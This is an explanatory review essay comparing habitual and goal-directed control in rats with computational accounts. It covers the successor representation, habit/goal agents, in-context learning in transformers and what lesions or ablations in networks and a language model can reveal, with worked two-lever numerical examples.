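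This is good evidence that the brain has a teaching signal that does not depend on reward. It is weaker evidence about habits in the strict sense, because the choices that such a signal helps to train could still be sensitive to devaluation. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025) noted that the team was still testing whether habits need action prediction errors. Habit experiments also usually silence the dorsolateral region of the striatum rather than the tail. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that dopamine linked to movement may carry this signal throughout the striatum. If so, the signal should also shrink with practice in the dorsolateral striatum, but van Elzelingen and colleagues found stable signals there over ten weeks.

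### Storing where actions lead

A rat that switches to R may not be planning either. The successor representation stores how often each later situation tends to follow the present one, and keeps the value of those situations separate. Carvalho and colleagues define it as

M(s, s̃) = the expected sum of γ^t × [1 if the situation at step t + 1 is s̃, otherwise 0]

where s is the starting situation, s̃ is a possible later one, and t counts steps from 0. A similar table can start from each action. To value an action, the rat multiplies each entry by the present value of the situation it refers to and adds up the results. Ignoring the discount (γ = 1), the entry for pellets after L is 0.8 and the entry for sucrose after R is 0.6. After the illness, L is worth 0.8 × 0 = 0 and R is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The rat switches to R, as it would under model-based control.

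Model-based control and the successor representation lead to different choices when the path to the food changes. Suppose pressing L opens a left tray of pellets 8 times in 10, and pressing R opens a right tray of sucrose 6 times in 10. After the illness, the experimenter withdraws the levers, swaps the contents of the trays, and lets the rat discover the change. Model-based control combines what the rat already knew, that L opens the left tray, with what it has just learned, that the left tray holds sucrose. L is now worth 0.8 and R is worth 0, so the rat goes back to L. The successor representation still predicts pellets after L and sucrose after R, so the rat stays with R. The rat would have to press the levers and visit the trays again to correct these predictions.

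| Method | What it stores for the levers | Choice after pellets lose their value | Choice after the trays also swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Where each lever leads | R | L |
| Model-free | Values of 0.8 and 0.6 | L | L |
| Repetition alone | Habit strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 | L | L |
| Successor representation | How often each food follows each lever | R | R |

A rat that chooses R after devaluation could be using model-based control or a successor representation. A rat that chooses L could be using a stored value or a habit with no value. Swapping the trays separates the first two methods, but a model-free rat would also choose L in that test, without taking the swap into account. An experimenter would therefore have to run both the devaluation test and the swap test.

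The successor representation gives up some flexibility to reduce computation. In a world with 1,000 situations and two actions, value iteration, a standard model-based method, takes on the order of 2 million steps per sweep and needs repeated sweeps. Using the successor representation takes about 1,000 multiplications for each action. However, its entries depend on how the animal usually behaves, so its estimates can be wrong when the best later choices change.

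### One network for both kinds of control

The methods above store different things for each kind of control, which may suggest that each kind needs its own circuit. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial agent in which habitual and goal-directed behavior share a network, and tested it with a simulated robot.

The agent has an internal variable, z, which Han and colleagues call its intention. The network uses z to predict what the robot will see, and a part called the policy network turns the resulting activations into movements. For habitual behavior, the agent draws z from a prior, a fixed distribution that contains no information about any goal. For goal-directed behavior, it searches for values of z that lead the network to predict the desired observation. The resulting distribution is the posterior. Both kinds of z go through the same policy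 network.

Training minimizes a quantity called free energy, along with a loss that rewards successful behavior:

free energy = prediction error + difference between posterior and prior

The second term keeps the values of z used for goals close to those used for habits, so goal-directed behavior can use movements the agent learned as habits. The agent learns its habits first and can then pursue goals without further training, because planning changes z while the prediction network's weights stay fixed.

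A two-lever example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let z be a single number (Han and colleagues use two), and suppose training leaves the network pressing R when z is below −0.6 and L otherwise. If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the agent presses L 73 percent of the time. When its goal is to find sucrose, the search settles on a posterior with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the agent presses R 96 percent of the time without any change to the network's weights.

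Devaluing the pellets would not by itself make the agent switch to sucrose. Han and colleagues distinguish a reward, which is a number to maximize, from a goal, which is a situation to reach. The agent would keep pressing L until something made sucrose its goal. Their design therefore shows that a single network can act both habitually and toward a goal, but not how it would determine that a habit no longer makes sense.

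Han and colleagues train the habitual mode with a model-free method that uses separate networks to estimate values. The agent uses those networks only during training. Afterwards it acts out of habit without reading a stored value, even though rewards shaped its habits. The habitual mode therefore does not fit neatly into either account of habit.

### Separate controllers by design

Bao, Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (September 2026). Their system, GEMS, has separate components for habits and goals, and a third that chooses between them. It controls simulated people in three-dimensional scenes.

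The Habitual Controller uses a list of 571 everyday habits from earlier studies and datasets, each paired with a cue. A language model picks the habits that suit a simulated person and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. When something in the scene is similar enough to a habit's cue, the controller may propose that habit. The Goal-directed Controller uses a language model to suggest actions, predict their results, and score how well those results serve the person's goal.

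The third component, the Arbiter, combines the scores using a formula inspired by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig:

U(a) = w × Q(a) + (1 − w) × H(a), with w = ρ × (1 − F)

Here ρ is the simulated person's usual preference for goal-directed control, and F rises with stress, exhaustion and mental load. Suppose lever L has a goal score of 0 and a habit strength of 0.9, and lever R has a goal score of 0.6 and a habit strength of 0. With ρ = 0.7 and no stress, w is 0.7, so L scores 0.27 and R scores 0.42. If stress raises F to 0.5, w falls to 0.35. L then scores 0.59 and R scores 0.21, so the person goes back to L.

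Bao and colleagues report that GEMS produced more human-like behavior than earlier systems, in evaluations that included studies with 94 participants. This suggests that adding habits makes simulated people more convincing. It does not show how habits form, because in GEMS a language model assigns their strengths at the start and practice does not build them up.

Both designs could keep pressing L in one mode and switch to R in the other, but damage would affect them differently. Deleting the list of habits in GEMS would stop its habitual behavior but leave the Goal-directed Controller working. Han and colleagues' agent has no such list, and damage to its policy network would impair both habitual and goal-directed behavior.

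An algorithm specifies what a system stores and how the system uses it, so researchers need other evidence, such as lesions, to learn which parts of the system carry it out. Daw and colleagues, for example, originally assigned tree search to the prefrontal cortex and the use of stored values to the dorsolateral striatum. They added that the competition might be better described as one between loops through the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum, and this required no change to their equations. Both artificial systems have two modes because their designers built them in, whereas some networks acquire flexible behavior through training alone.

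## In-context learning: flexible behavior from fixed weights

A language model that reads that a food has made people ill can stop recommending it, although reading changes none of its weights and its designers gave it no separate planning component. Today's language models are transformers, networks that compare the items in their input with one another. These comparisons let new information change the result of a calculation whose rules stay the same.

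### How a frozen network can change its choice

A transformer breaks its input into items, such as words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention first gives each item information from other items, or only from earlier items in a language model. A small network, the same for every item, then transforms the result. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes a common hypothesis that transformers are flexible because the information retrieved by early layers changes what later layers compute.

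For each item, the weights produce a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. The network multiplies one item's query by another item's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a match score. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1:

share of item j = e^(score of j) / Σ e^(score of k)

Each item collects the other items' values in proportion to how closely its query matches their keys. Training fixes how the network computes queries and keys, but which items match depends on the input.

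The two-lever choice can be written as five items. Two lever records give the odds that lever L brings a pellet (8 in 10) and that lever R brings sucrose (6 in 10). Two food records give the value of a pellet and of a drop of sucrose, which is 1 for each. The last item is a request for a choice. Suppose the weights give a match score of 4 to a food record and a lever record for the same food, and 0 when the foods differ. In the first layer, the pellet record gets e^4/(e^4 + 1), or 98 percent, of its information from the record for L and 2 percent from the record for R. The sucrose record does the reverse. The small network then multiplies the information each food record has collected by the value of that food. In the second layer, the network adds up the results for each lever at the request. L gets 0.8 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.8 and R gets 0.6, so the network chooses L.

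If the pellet record is changed so that a pellet is worth 0, L gets 0.8 × (0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1), or about 0.02, and R gets 0.6 × (0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1), or about 0.59. The network switches to R, as model-based control does, without pressing L again or changing any weight.

The match scores in this example are invented. The example shows that fixed weights can do the calculation, but training might not produce such weights, and a real network could get R in a different way.

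### How training produces the ability

Some networks could adapt without weight changes before language models made this ability well known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with recurrent networks that Wang and colleagues published in 2018. The connections in a recurrent network form loops, so its activations can carry information about past events. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the networks on series of related tasks, such as choices between options whose chances of reward differed from task to task. The trained networks could adapt to a new task of the same kind through changes in their activations, while their weights stayed fixed. This adaptation was faster than the learning in the weights that had produced it.

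In the lever example, such a network would train on thousands of pairs of levers, each with its own rewards. Given a new pair, it could try both levers and settle on the better one, keeping track of their rewards only in its activations. Researchers call this training metalearning, or learning to learn. Wang and colleagues used it to explain several puzzling findings about dopamine and the prefrontal cortex.

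Language models acquire the ability to learn in context from ordinary text that isn't arranged as a series of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters to find out which properties of the data matter. Each sequence contained eight labeled characters and a ninth whose label the network had to supply. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the answers in its weights. In some sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could also read the answer from the input.

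The researchers then tested each kind of learning separately, using two new characters with arbitrary labels for in-context learning and a familiar character that appeared nowhere else in the input for in-weight learning. Transformers learned more in context when characters came in bursts and when there were many rare characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weight learning. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, as a word can have several meanings. Some networks learned in context early in training and later came to rely more on their weights.

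The two kinds of learning coexisted best when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies falling about as steeply as word frequencies do in many languages. Recurrent networks of similar size did not learn in context from the same data. Wang and colleagues' recurrent networks did learn in context, but they had trained on a series of tasks that favored it.

Training affects people in a similar way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, had 530 people and small transformers learn which digit went with an image. The image appeared in the center of a ring of seven images and seven digits, which alternated. The correct digit always lay three steps clockwise from the copy of the central image on the ring. A learner could discover this rule or memorize the digit for each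 image.

One group of 30 people trained on images that were all equally common. They later scored 86 percent on new images, which required the rule, and 7 percent when only memory could help. Another group of 30 trained mostly on a few recurring images and scored 17 percent on new images and 97 percent when only memory could help. Guessing would give about 10 percent. Mixing the two kinds of training let both people and transformers learn both strategies. Unlike the transformers, people also benefited from seeing varied examples early.

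Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also put the strategies in conflict by placing a familiar image in a ring where the rule pointed to a different digit from the one in training. People and transformers that had trained on a few recurring images tended to give the digit from training. This resembles the persistence of an overtrained rat, but neither digit had lost any value, and the trials had no correct answer. The trials test whether a learner relied on memory or on the input, which a devaluation test does not measure.

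### Two kinds of learning in one network

When a network can learn in both ways, success in one may reduce learning in the other. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) used this interaction to explain why the best order for examples depends on the categories people are learning. In an earlier experiment, people learned categories defined by a simple rule better from blocked examples, where all the members of one category came before the other. They learned categories without a simple rule better from interleaved examples, which mixed the categories in random order. The advantages were modest, at 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations respectively. Psychologists have often explained such results by proposing one learning system for rules and another that builds up associations gradually.

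Russin and colleagues adapted the task for transformers. Each item had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, with eight possible values each. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category, so short lines might belong to A and long lines to B. In the other version, the researchers rotated the category boundary by 45 degrees, so both features mattered. The researchers gave the network 32 of the 64 possible items as examples, either in blocks or interleaved, and tested it on the other 32.

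They began with transformers that had random weights and so could learn only by changing those weights. These networks did better with interleaved items in both versions. When the items came in blocks, training on category B overwrote what the weights had stored about category A, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Other transformers were first trained on 12,000 category tasks, all rule-like and blocked. They could then infer the rule of a new task from the 32 examples in their input while their weights stayed frozen. They did better when the examples came in blocks and did poorly on the rotated tasks.

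Russin and colleagues then let these networks also change their weights. On rule-like tasks with blocked examples, the networks made almost no errors from the start, so their weights changed little. On rotated tasks, in-context learning failed, the resulting errors changed the weights, and catastrophic forgetting returned whenever the examples came in blocks. A single network showed a blocking advantage on one kind of task and an interleaving advantage on the other, as people had.

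The suppression follows from how networks learn. With the training objective Russin and colleagues used, the error signal for the correct answer is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that answer. The signal is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 50 times as large, 0.5, when p is 0.5. Under the simplest training rule, the weights of the output layer would change in proportion to this signal. Russin and colleagues used a rule that rescales the weight changes, so the ratio in their networks would differ.

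### New combinations and lasting memory

A second task tested whether networks could combine what they had learned. Russin and colleagues took it from an experiment in which people learned where colored animals belonged on a grid. Color determined one coordinate and animal the other, so someone who knew where blue things and alligators went could place a blue alligator without having seen one. People studied 9 of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column. Of the 58 people who studied them in blocks, 47 could place the other 16, compared with 36 of the 60 who studied them interleaved.

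Transformers that could learn only through their weights memorized the 9 training examples but failed on the other 16 combinations. Transformers first trained on thousands of similar grids placed new combinations almost perfectly, and did better when the examples were blocked than when they were interleaved. When the researchers rotated the grid so that color and animal each affected both coordinates, these transformers failed to learn it in context. They learned through weight changes instead, and did better with interleaved examples. The original experiment did not include a rotated grid, so an interleaving advantage in people is a prediction that others can test.

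One weakness is that the researchers had trained these networks only on blocked, rule-like tasks. They confirmed that this choice produced the blocking advantage, so the match with human behavior on this point was partly built in. Their experiment with two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, partly addresses this weakness, because both had learned from ordinary text and received no further training on the grid task. Given the 9 examples in their input, the models placed new combinations well, did better when the examples were blocked, and did poorly on the rotated grid. Something in ordinary text can evidently produce these effects, though Russin and colleagues can only speculate about what it is.

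In-context learning also has the drawback of poorer retention. When the researchers tested networks without the examples in the input, those that had made more errors while learning remembered more. Russin and colleagues cite similar findings in people. When people have little to keep in mind, they learn quickly and their brains show weaker signals of surprise at rewards, but they remember less later. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports Frank's explanation that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, whereas error-free learning in context adds flexibility without engaging that memory in the same way.

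### One network or two systems?

In a passage headed "One Network or Two Systems for Category Learning?", Russin and colleagues apply these results to an old dispute. Some psychologists argue that most findings can be explained by a single system that compares items by their similarity and attends to some features more than others. Others argue for several systems, because some conditions help one kind of category learning and hinder another. Psychologists also call this pattern a double dissociation, but it is found in people's behavior, whereas the one in the rat striatum comes from damage to different parts of the brain.

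Russin and colleagues argue that one network can produce two kinds of learning behavior. In their model, in-context and in-weight learning are not separate systems, but they have different properties and compete to drive what the network learns. In-context learning resembles the explicit, verbal system of older theories, and in-weight learning resembles the gradual one.

They also describe several other observations that the model could explain. Children have trouble with rule-based categories but can match adults when categories depend on overall resemblance. Similarly, the networks acquire in-context learning only after much training. People tend to try explicit rules first, and in the networks in-context learning can act first because it needs no weight changes. Brain scans show considerable overlap between the areas active in the two kinds of task, which is hard to explain with independent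 modules but unsurprising if both processes run throughout one network.

Russin and colleagues concede that their networks are probably unrealistically homogeneous. The networks have no modules, while in the brain the prefrontal cortex is particularly important for working memory and for following rules. They speculate that because this area tends to hold information until something updates it, in-context learning may become partly localized there. A modest difference between regions could then grow into a division of labor through experience.

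That suggestion concerns the prefrontal cortex, but the habit experiments also contrast two parts of the striatum. It does not explain why silencing the dorsolateral striatum restores sensitivity to devaluation. The model does weaken one argument for separate systems, because a behavioral double dissociation alone is no longer enough to establish them. The lesion results are stronger evidence because they show which behaviors depend on each region.

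### Two mechanisms behind in-context learning

Gibson and colleagues found two mechanisms for in-context learning. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences made from ten possible symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, in which the current symbol determines the chances of each next symbol. They varied how many chains the networks trained on, then tested them on sequences from new chains.

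A network trained on many chains developed an induction head, a two-layer circuit. The first layer adds a copy of the previous item to each item. The second layer finds the items that followed earlier occurrences of the current item and uses them to predict what comes next. Given the record "L, pellet, R, sucrose, L", an induction head matches the last L with the first one and predicts a pellet. It needs no prior knowledge of this pair of levers, so it also works on new chains.

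A network trained on few chains developed what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. This head summarizes all the neighboring pairs in the sequence as one list of numbers, which identifies the chain. Later parts of the network combine this summary with the current symbol and output the probabilities for the next symbol that the weights store for that chain. When the researchers replaced the summary from chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted according to chain B, even though its input still came from chain A.

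Recognizing a familiar chain takes less input than estimating the chances from scratch, but a network that has memorized its training chains does poorly on a new one. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them. Those trained on more chains developed induction heads first, and many switched to memorizing later in training. The researchers estimated that networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains would not end up memorizing them. They also found that a recognition circuit can generalize if its summary is large enough and its training varied enough, so the same mechanism does not always produce the same behavior.

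These experiments used networks and sequences much simpler than language models and text, but they show that a network adapting in context may be using knowledge stored in its weights rather than knowledge from the input. In the two-lever example, a recognition circuit might use the input only to identify a familiar chamber, then rely on its weights to determine which lever brings pellets.

### Finding a reward without standard planning

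A task with places and rewards comes closer to the rat experiments. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in new environments, which were five-by-five grids or branching mazes. The network received a record of earlier exploration, with each entry giving a location, a move, the next location and any reward. It then received a current location and had to output the best move. Every location appeared as a random list of numbers that changed from one environment to the next, so the network could not simply recognize where it was.

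After encountering the reward once in a new grid, the transformer performed almost as well as possible. When its record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in more than 60 percent of tests, while random moves did so in 2 percent. Two versions of Q-learning, a model-free method, did worse with the same experience. That comparison favors the transformer because it had already trained on many similar environments.

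Fang and Rajan then looked for signs of the standard methods inside the network. If it relied on values, its activations should show how good each location was. In the grids, the activations seemed to show this, but the apparent values matched straight-line distance to the reward better than they matched the value of the available moves. In the mazes, they could read reliable values only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide the network from far away.

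When choosing a move, the network drew mainly on entries near its location and near the reward. Conventional planning would require it to retrieve the steps in between at that moment, but blocking its access to them did not spoil its choices.

In the grids, the network appears to arrange the locations into a map, calculate the direction of the reward and move that way. The mazes require a different method. The largest has 127 locations, and the network should take a left or right branch only at the six between the entrance and the reward. From almost everywhere else, it should go back toward the entrance. While processing its record, the network marks the entries that lie on the route to the reward. To choose a move, it checks whether its current location is marked and, if not, goes back.

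Fang and Rajan conclude that the network stores intermediate results alongside its memories of exploration and is neither model-free nor model-based. The food records in the two-lever example similarly hold partial results before the network is asked to choose. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Fang and Rajan look for a search along the route at the moment of choice, but someone who defines model-based control as using knowledge of where actions lead could also count a route that the network had worked out earlier.

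The finding still illustrates the risk of inferring a mechanism from flexible behavior. Fang and Rajan note that earlier researchers had inferred model-based planning from the behavior of similar networks. They acknowledge that other tasks may produce more conventional planning. They analyzed only the best of five trained networks in detail, so the others may have differed.

### Why in-context learning is not the same as goal-directed control

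In-context learning resembles goal-directed control in its speed, and in-weight learning resembles habit. In-context learning adapts at once, as a goal-directed rat does after devaluation, while in-weight learning usually takes many repetitions, as habits do. In *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses*, Capone and Falorsi (2024) come close to equating in-context learning with goal-directed control. They introduce their work on networks that adapt with fixed weights by contrasting habitual with goal-directed behavior, and they stress how quickly goal-directed behavior adapts.

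Capone and Falorsi's model shows why adapting quickly is different from being sensitive to value. The activity of one network serves as the weights of another, so learning can proceed while every real weight stays fixed. In one experiment, the model chose repeatedly among options with different payoffs. It had been trained to imitate policy gradient learning, which uses the reward after each action to adjust how likely that action is. This method is model-free, so a network that had used it to learn to press L for pellets would at first keep pressing after the pellets lost their value elsewhere.

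Copying from the input can also be insensitive to outcomes. Suppose the input lists a rat's last ten presses, nine on L and one on R, followed by a statement that pellets are now worthless. A circuit that predicts the next press from how often each lever appears will still give L a probability of 0.9, because the statement doesn't change the counts. The rule for habits without values gave L the same strength, but here the preference arises within a single input, with no change to the weights.

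Weights can also hold the knowledge that goal-directed action requires. When Yin, Knowlton and Balleine used a drug to block the strengthening of connections in the posterior dorsomedial striatum, their rats failed to learn which lever brought which food. Their goal-directed action therefore seems to have depended on lasting changes in connections, the brain's nearest counterpart to in-weight learning. A network could also act in a goal-directed way if it had learned in training which food each lever brings and its input supplied only new information about the pellets.

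| Where the network keeps what it has learned | A way to switch to R after pellets lose their value | A way to keep choosing L |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Combine records of where the levers lead with what each food is now worth | Copy the most frequent earlier choice |
| Weights | Combine stored knowledge of where the levers lead with news about the pellets | Use a stored preference for L |

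The two kinds of learning also interact differently in networks and in rats. In Russin and colleagues' networks, the weights change little when in-context learning succeeds. If in-context learning corresponded to goal-directed control, rats that reliably earned food by goal-directed action should be slow to form habits. Yet rats in Bouton's laboratory formed habits when their rewards became predictable, and Killcross and Coutureau suspect that goal-directed and habit learning happen together from the start.

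A defender of the equation could reply that a brain may give each system its own error signal. The network has only one, which shrinks as soon as its answers are right, whichever kind of learning produced them. Under Miller and colleagues' habit rule, habits are learned from what the animal does. Early in training, the habit system still predicts the animal's presses poorly, so the habit can grow even while those presses succeed. This would explain the habits, but it requires separate error signals, which the single network lacks.

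Russin and colleagues did not test the equation. They mention model-based and model-free learning among the distinctions that inspired their work, but their tasks require category labels and grid locations. Each item has one correct answer, and no outcome loses its value. Fang and Rajan's environments contain a reward, but it is always worth reaching, so their results cannot show whether the network would stop heading for a reward that had become worthless.

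## Finding separate parts in a network by damaging it

Training can divide the work inside a network even when its designer did not. To find such divisions, researchers damage the network and see which abilities it loses, much as neuroscientists do with rats' brains. Removing or zeroing a part is called ablation. It is easier than surgery because researchers can restore one part and remove another, but the results are not much easier to interpret. In the early 1990s, psychologists were already arguing about what researchers can conclude from such damage, using small networks that matched simple patterns or read words.

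### From opposite deficits to separate systems

The lesion experiments on the two parts of the striatum formed a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task 1 but spares task 2 and another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients, and have usually inferred from it that the two tasks depend on separate systems. One patient is not enough to support that inference. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Walking and running may still use the same knee, because running demands more of it. A second person who could run but not walk would rule out that explanation.

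Reading disorders are a standard example of using damage to look for separate parts. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient, KT, who read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47 percent of the irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest invented words. Some researchers concluded from such cases that the brain has one route for looking up known words and another for applying spelling rules.

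Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a double dissociation implies only that each task has some part specific to it, and doesn't show what that part does. Short-term and long-term memory, for example, could share a huge system and differ in one small component each. If a system without specialized parts could produce the same deficits, the deficits are not evidence against such a system.

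One such alternative is a single system damaged to different degrees. Suppose a patient with a mild injury to the system scores 90 percent on task 1 and 60 percent on task 2, and a patient with a severe injury to it scores 20 and 40 percent. The first patient's better task is task 1 and the second's is task 2, but the second patient scores lower than the first on both. Two tasks that depend on the same system in different ways could produce these scores. Psychologists call this pattern a resource artefact. To rule it out, researchers must show that each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks.

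### Opposite deficits in one reading network

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed that damaging a network can impair its reading of concrete words more than abstract words, or the reverse, even when it has no separate components for the two. Patients with reading disorders show both patterns. One read 55 percent of abstract words correctly but only 36 percent of concrete words, and another read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones. Plaut's result means that these opposite deficits don't establish that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

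He used a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) that turned the letters of a word into a meaning and the meaning into a pronunciation. It had learned 40 words. Each meaning was a pattern over 98 features, and concrete words had more active features than abstract ones. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an inaccurate pattern toward the meaning of a word the network had learned.

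Removing connections between the letter units and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Both sites helped with both kinds of word, but Bullinaria explains that concrete words, with their richer patterns, relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

This difference between the sites was only a tendency. Malharin and colleagues note that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. Plaut warned that this affects research on single patients, because two injuries of the same size to the same pathway can leave opposite deficits. A pair of contrasting patients may therefore differ only by chance.

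Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another, so it had no hidden layer that could specialize. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words until the networks did equally well on both. Then they made ten copies of each version and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random.

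Damaging the connections from letters to meanings made most of the 100 copies do worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, though at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. Training had therefore produced some division of labor, even in this very simple network.

The researchers measured how far each network's output was from the correct pattern and set no minimum size for a difference between the two kinds of word, so some of the opposite cases may be random variation around an average. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* interprets a similar result this way. The apparent double dissociations in its single-route network were the two tails of a bell curve.

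### Whether the effect survives in larger networks

Bullinaria and Chater found that the size of the network matters. In their 1993 experiments, a network with 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units learned to copy a string of eight binary digits. For 32 of the 256 possible strings, it had to flip the last three digits instead. Damaging it in different ways gave opposite results:

| Damage | Errors on regular strings | Errors on exceptions |
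|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights by the same factor | 0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| Removing one particular connection | 41.5% | 0% |

The network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, yet losing a single unit or connection could ruin its performance on one kind of string. Bullinaria and Chater could not identify any function that these units performed on their own, so a double dissociation between regular strings and exceptions did not mean the network had a separate part for each.

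An output unit adds up contributions from many hidden units, so the effect of removing one depends on how large its contribution is compared with the total. If a total of 4 comes from a hundred contributions of about 0.04 each, losing any one changes little. If it comes from contributions of 6, −5 and 3, losing the first leaves −2, and the unit gives the wrong answer. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a similar task. Many single contributions were larger than the total in the smaller network, but very few were in the larger one. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

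In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater reported that double dissociations disappeared as they made their networks larger and more distributed, leaving only the pattern in which damage harmed exceptions before regular items. This follows from how networks learn. In a reading network, training on "dint" also improves "tint", because the two need similar weight changes, while training on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Regular items reinforce one another, so they produce larger total inputs to the output units.

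Suppose an output unit needs a total input of at least 2.2 to count as correct. It receives 10 for a regular word and 4 for an exception. Halving the weights into that unit reduces the totals to 5 and 2, so only the exception fails. Damage that weakens the whole network therefore tends to remove what the network learned last and least firmly. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that, without small-scale artefacts, a network needs modules to show a double dissociation.

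This seems to contradict Plaut, but Bullinaria later argued that the disagreement was mostly about the word "module". Damage at each site in Plaut's network mainly harmed one kind of word, as Bullinaria's account would predict, and the two sites contributed different amounts to processing each kind. Whether to call them modules is a matter of definition. Bullinaria's argument explains the difference between the sites, but not why damage to the same site sometimes produced opposite deficits. Those deficits may be artefacts of the network's small size, since its hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Enlarging the network could test this.

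Bullinaria also found an exception to the 1995 conclusion. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular items appeared. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mostly harmed performance on regular items, while heavy damage mostly harmed performance on irregular ones. By varying both the amount of damage and whether he removed hidden units or connections, he could produce a true double dissociation in a large distributed network.

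The effect depends on a careful balance between how regular the items are and how often they occur. This balance could arise naturally in language, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Inferring separate systems from a double dissociation is therefore unsafe in general, though it may be right in a particular case. Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it.

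### What this means for the striatal lesions

Plaut's warning applies most directly to single patients, because their injuries are accidental and researchers are more likely to write about unusual cases. Suppose damage to one pathway impairs performance on abstract words more in 80 percent of networks and on concrete words more in the other 20 percent. A researcher who searched 100 damaged networks could find about 20 with the less common deficit, pair one with a more typical case, and report a double dissociation, even though both networks had damage to the same pathway. But in a random group of ten networks, at least six would show the more common deficit about 97 percent of the time.

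The striatal experiments compared groups of animals with damage at sites the experimenters had chosen in advance. A reliable difference between such groups reflects what damage at each site usually does, so it is stronger evidence than a pair of contrasting patients. The direction of the effects is also evidence against a single shared resource. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation again, whereas losing part of a resource the behavior needed should have made them less sensitive.

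Recovery after damage can also exaggerate a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, word frequency and spelling regularity combined to produce only a small difference in performance, but retraining turned this into a strong dissociation. Some differences between groups of rats with permanent lesions could have developed in the same way, which is another reason to give more weight to experiments that silence an area briefly.

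None of these experiments shows what a site computes. The clean-up units in Plaut's network pull any inaccurate meaning toward a known one, but concrete words depend on this more, so the average deficits alone could make the units look like a concrete-word area. The dorsolateral striatum could likewise perform an operation that both habits and goal-directed actions use, with habits depending on it more. Crego and colleagues' rats adapted less well to a new rule when this region was silenced, which suggests that it does more than run habits. In an artificial network, researchers can investigate what a site computes by examining the activations and weights directly, which is one reason to study damage to language models.

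### Disabling recall and reasoning in a language model

Several recent experiments have looked for a division between recalling stored information and reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (October 2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues reported a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, using 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. A typical recall prompt asked for the capital of France, while a typical reasoning prompt stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts were puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

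The researchers recorded the model's activations on the last item of each prompt and looked for components that responded differently to recall and reasoning tasks. The components were layers, attention heads (units within a layer that each carry out their own attention step) and single neurons. The researchers then disabled the components that had favored recall or reasoning and measured performance again. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen components.

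| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

The random control shows that the larger drops did not come from the amount of damage alone. But the evidence is thin. One prompt is 3.3 percent of a set of 30, so a drop of 2 percent can't come from simply counting wrong answers in a single run, and a drop of 15 percent is only four or five prompts. The researchers also used the same 60 prompts to find the components and to test them, which tends to favor components that suit those prompts.

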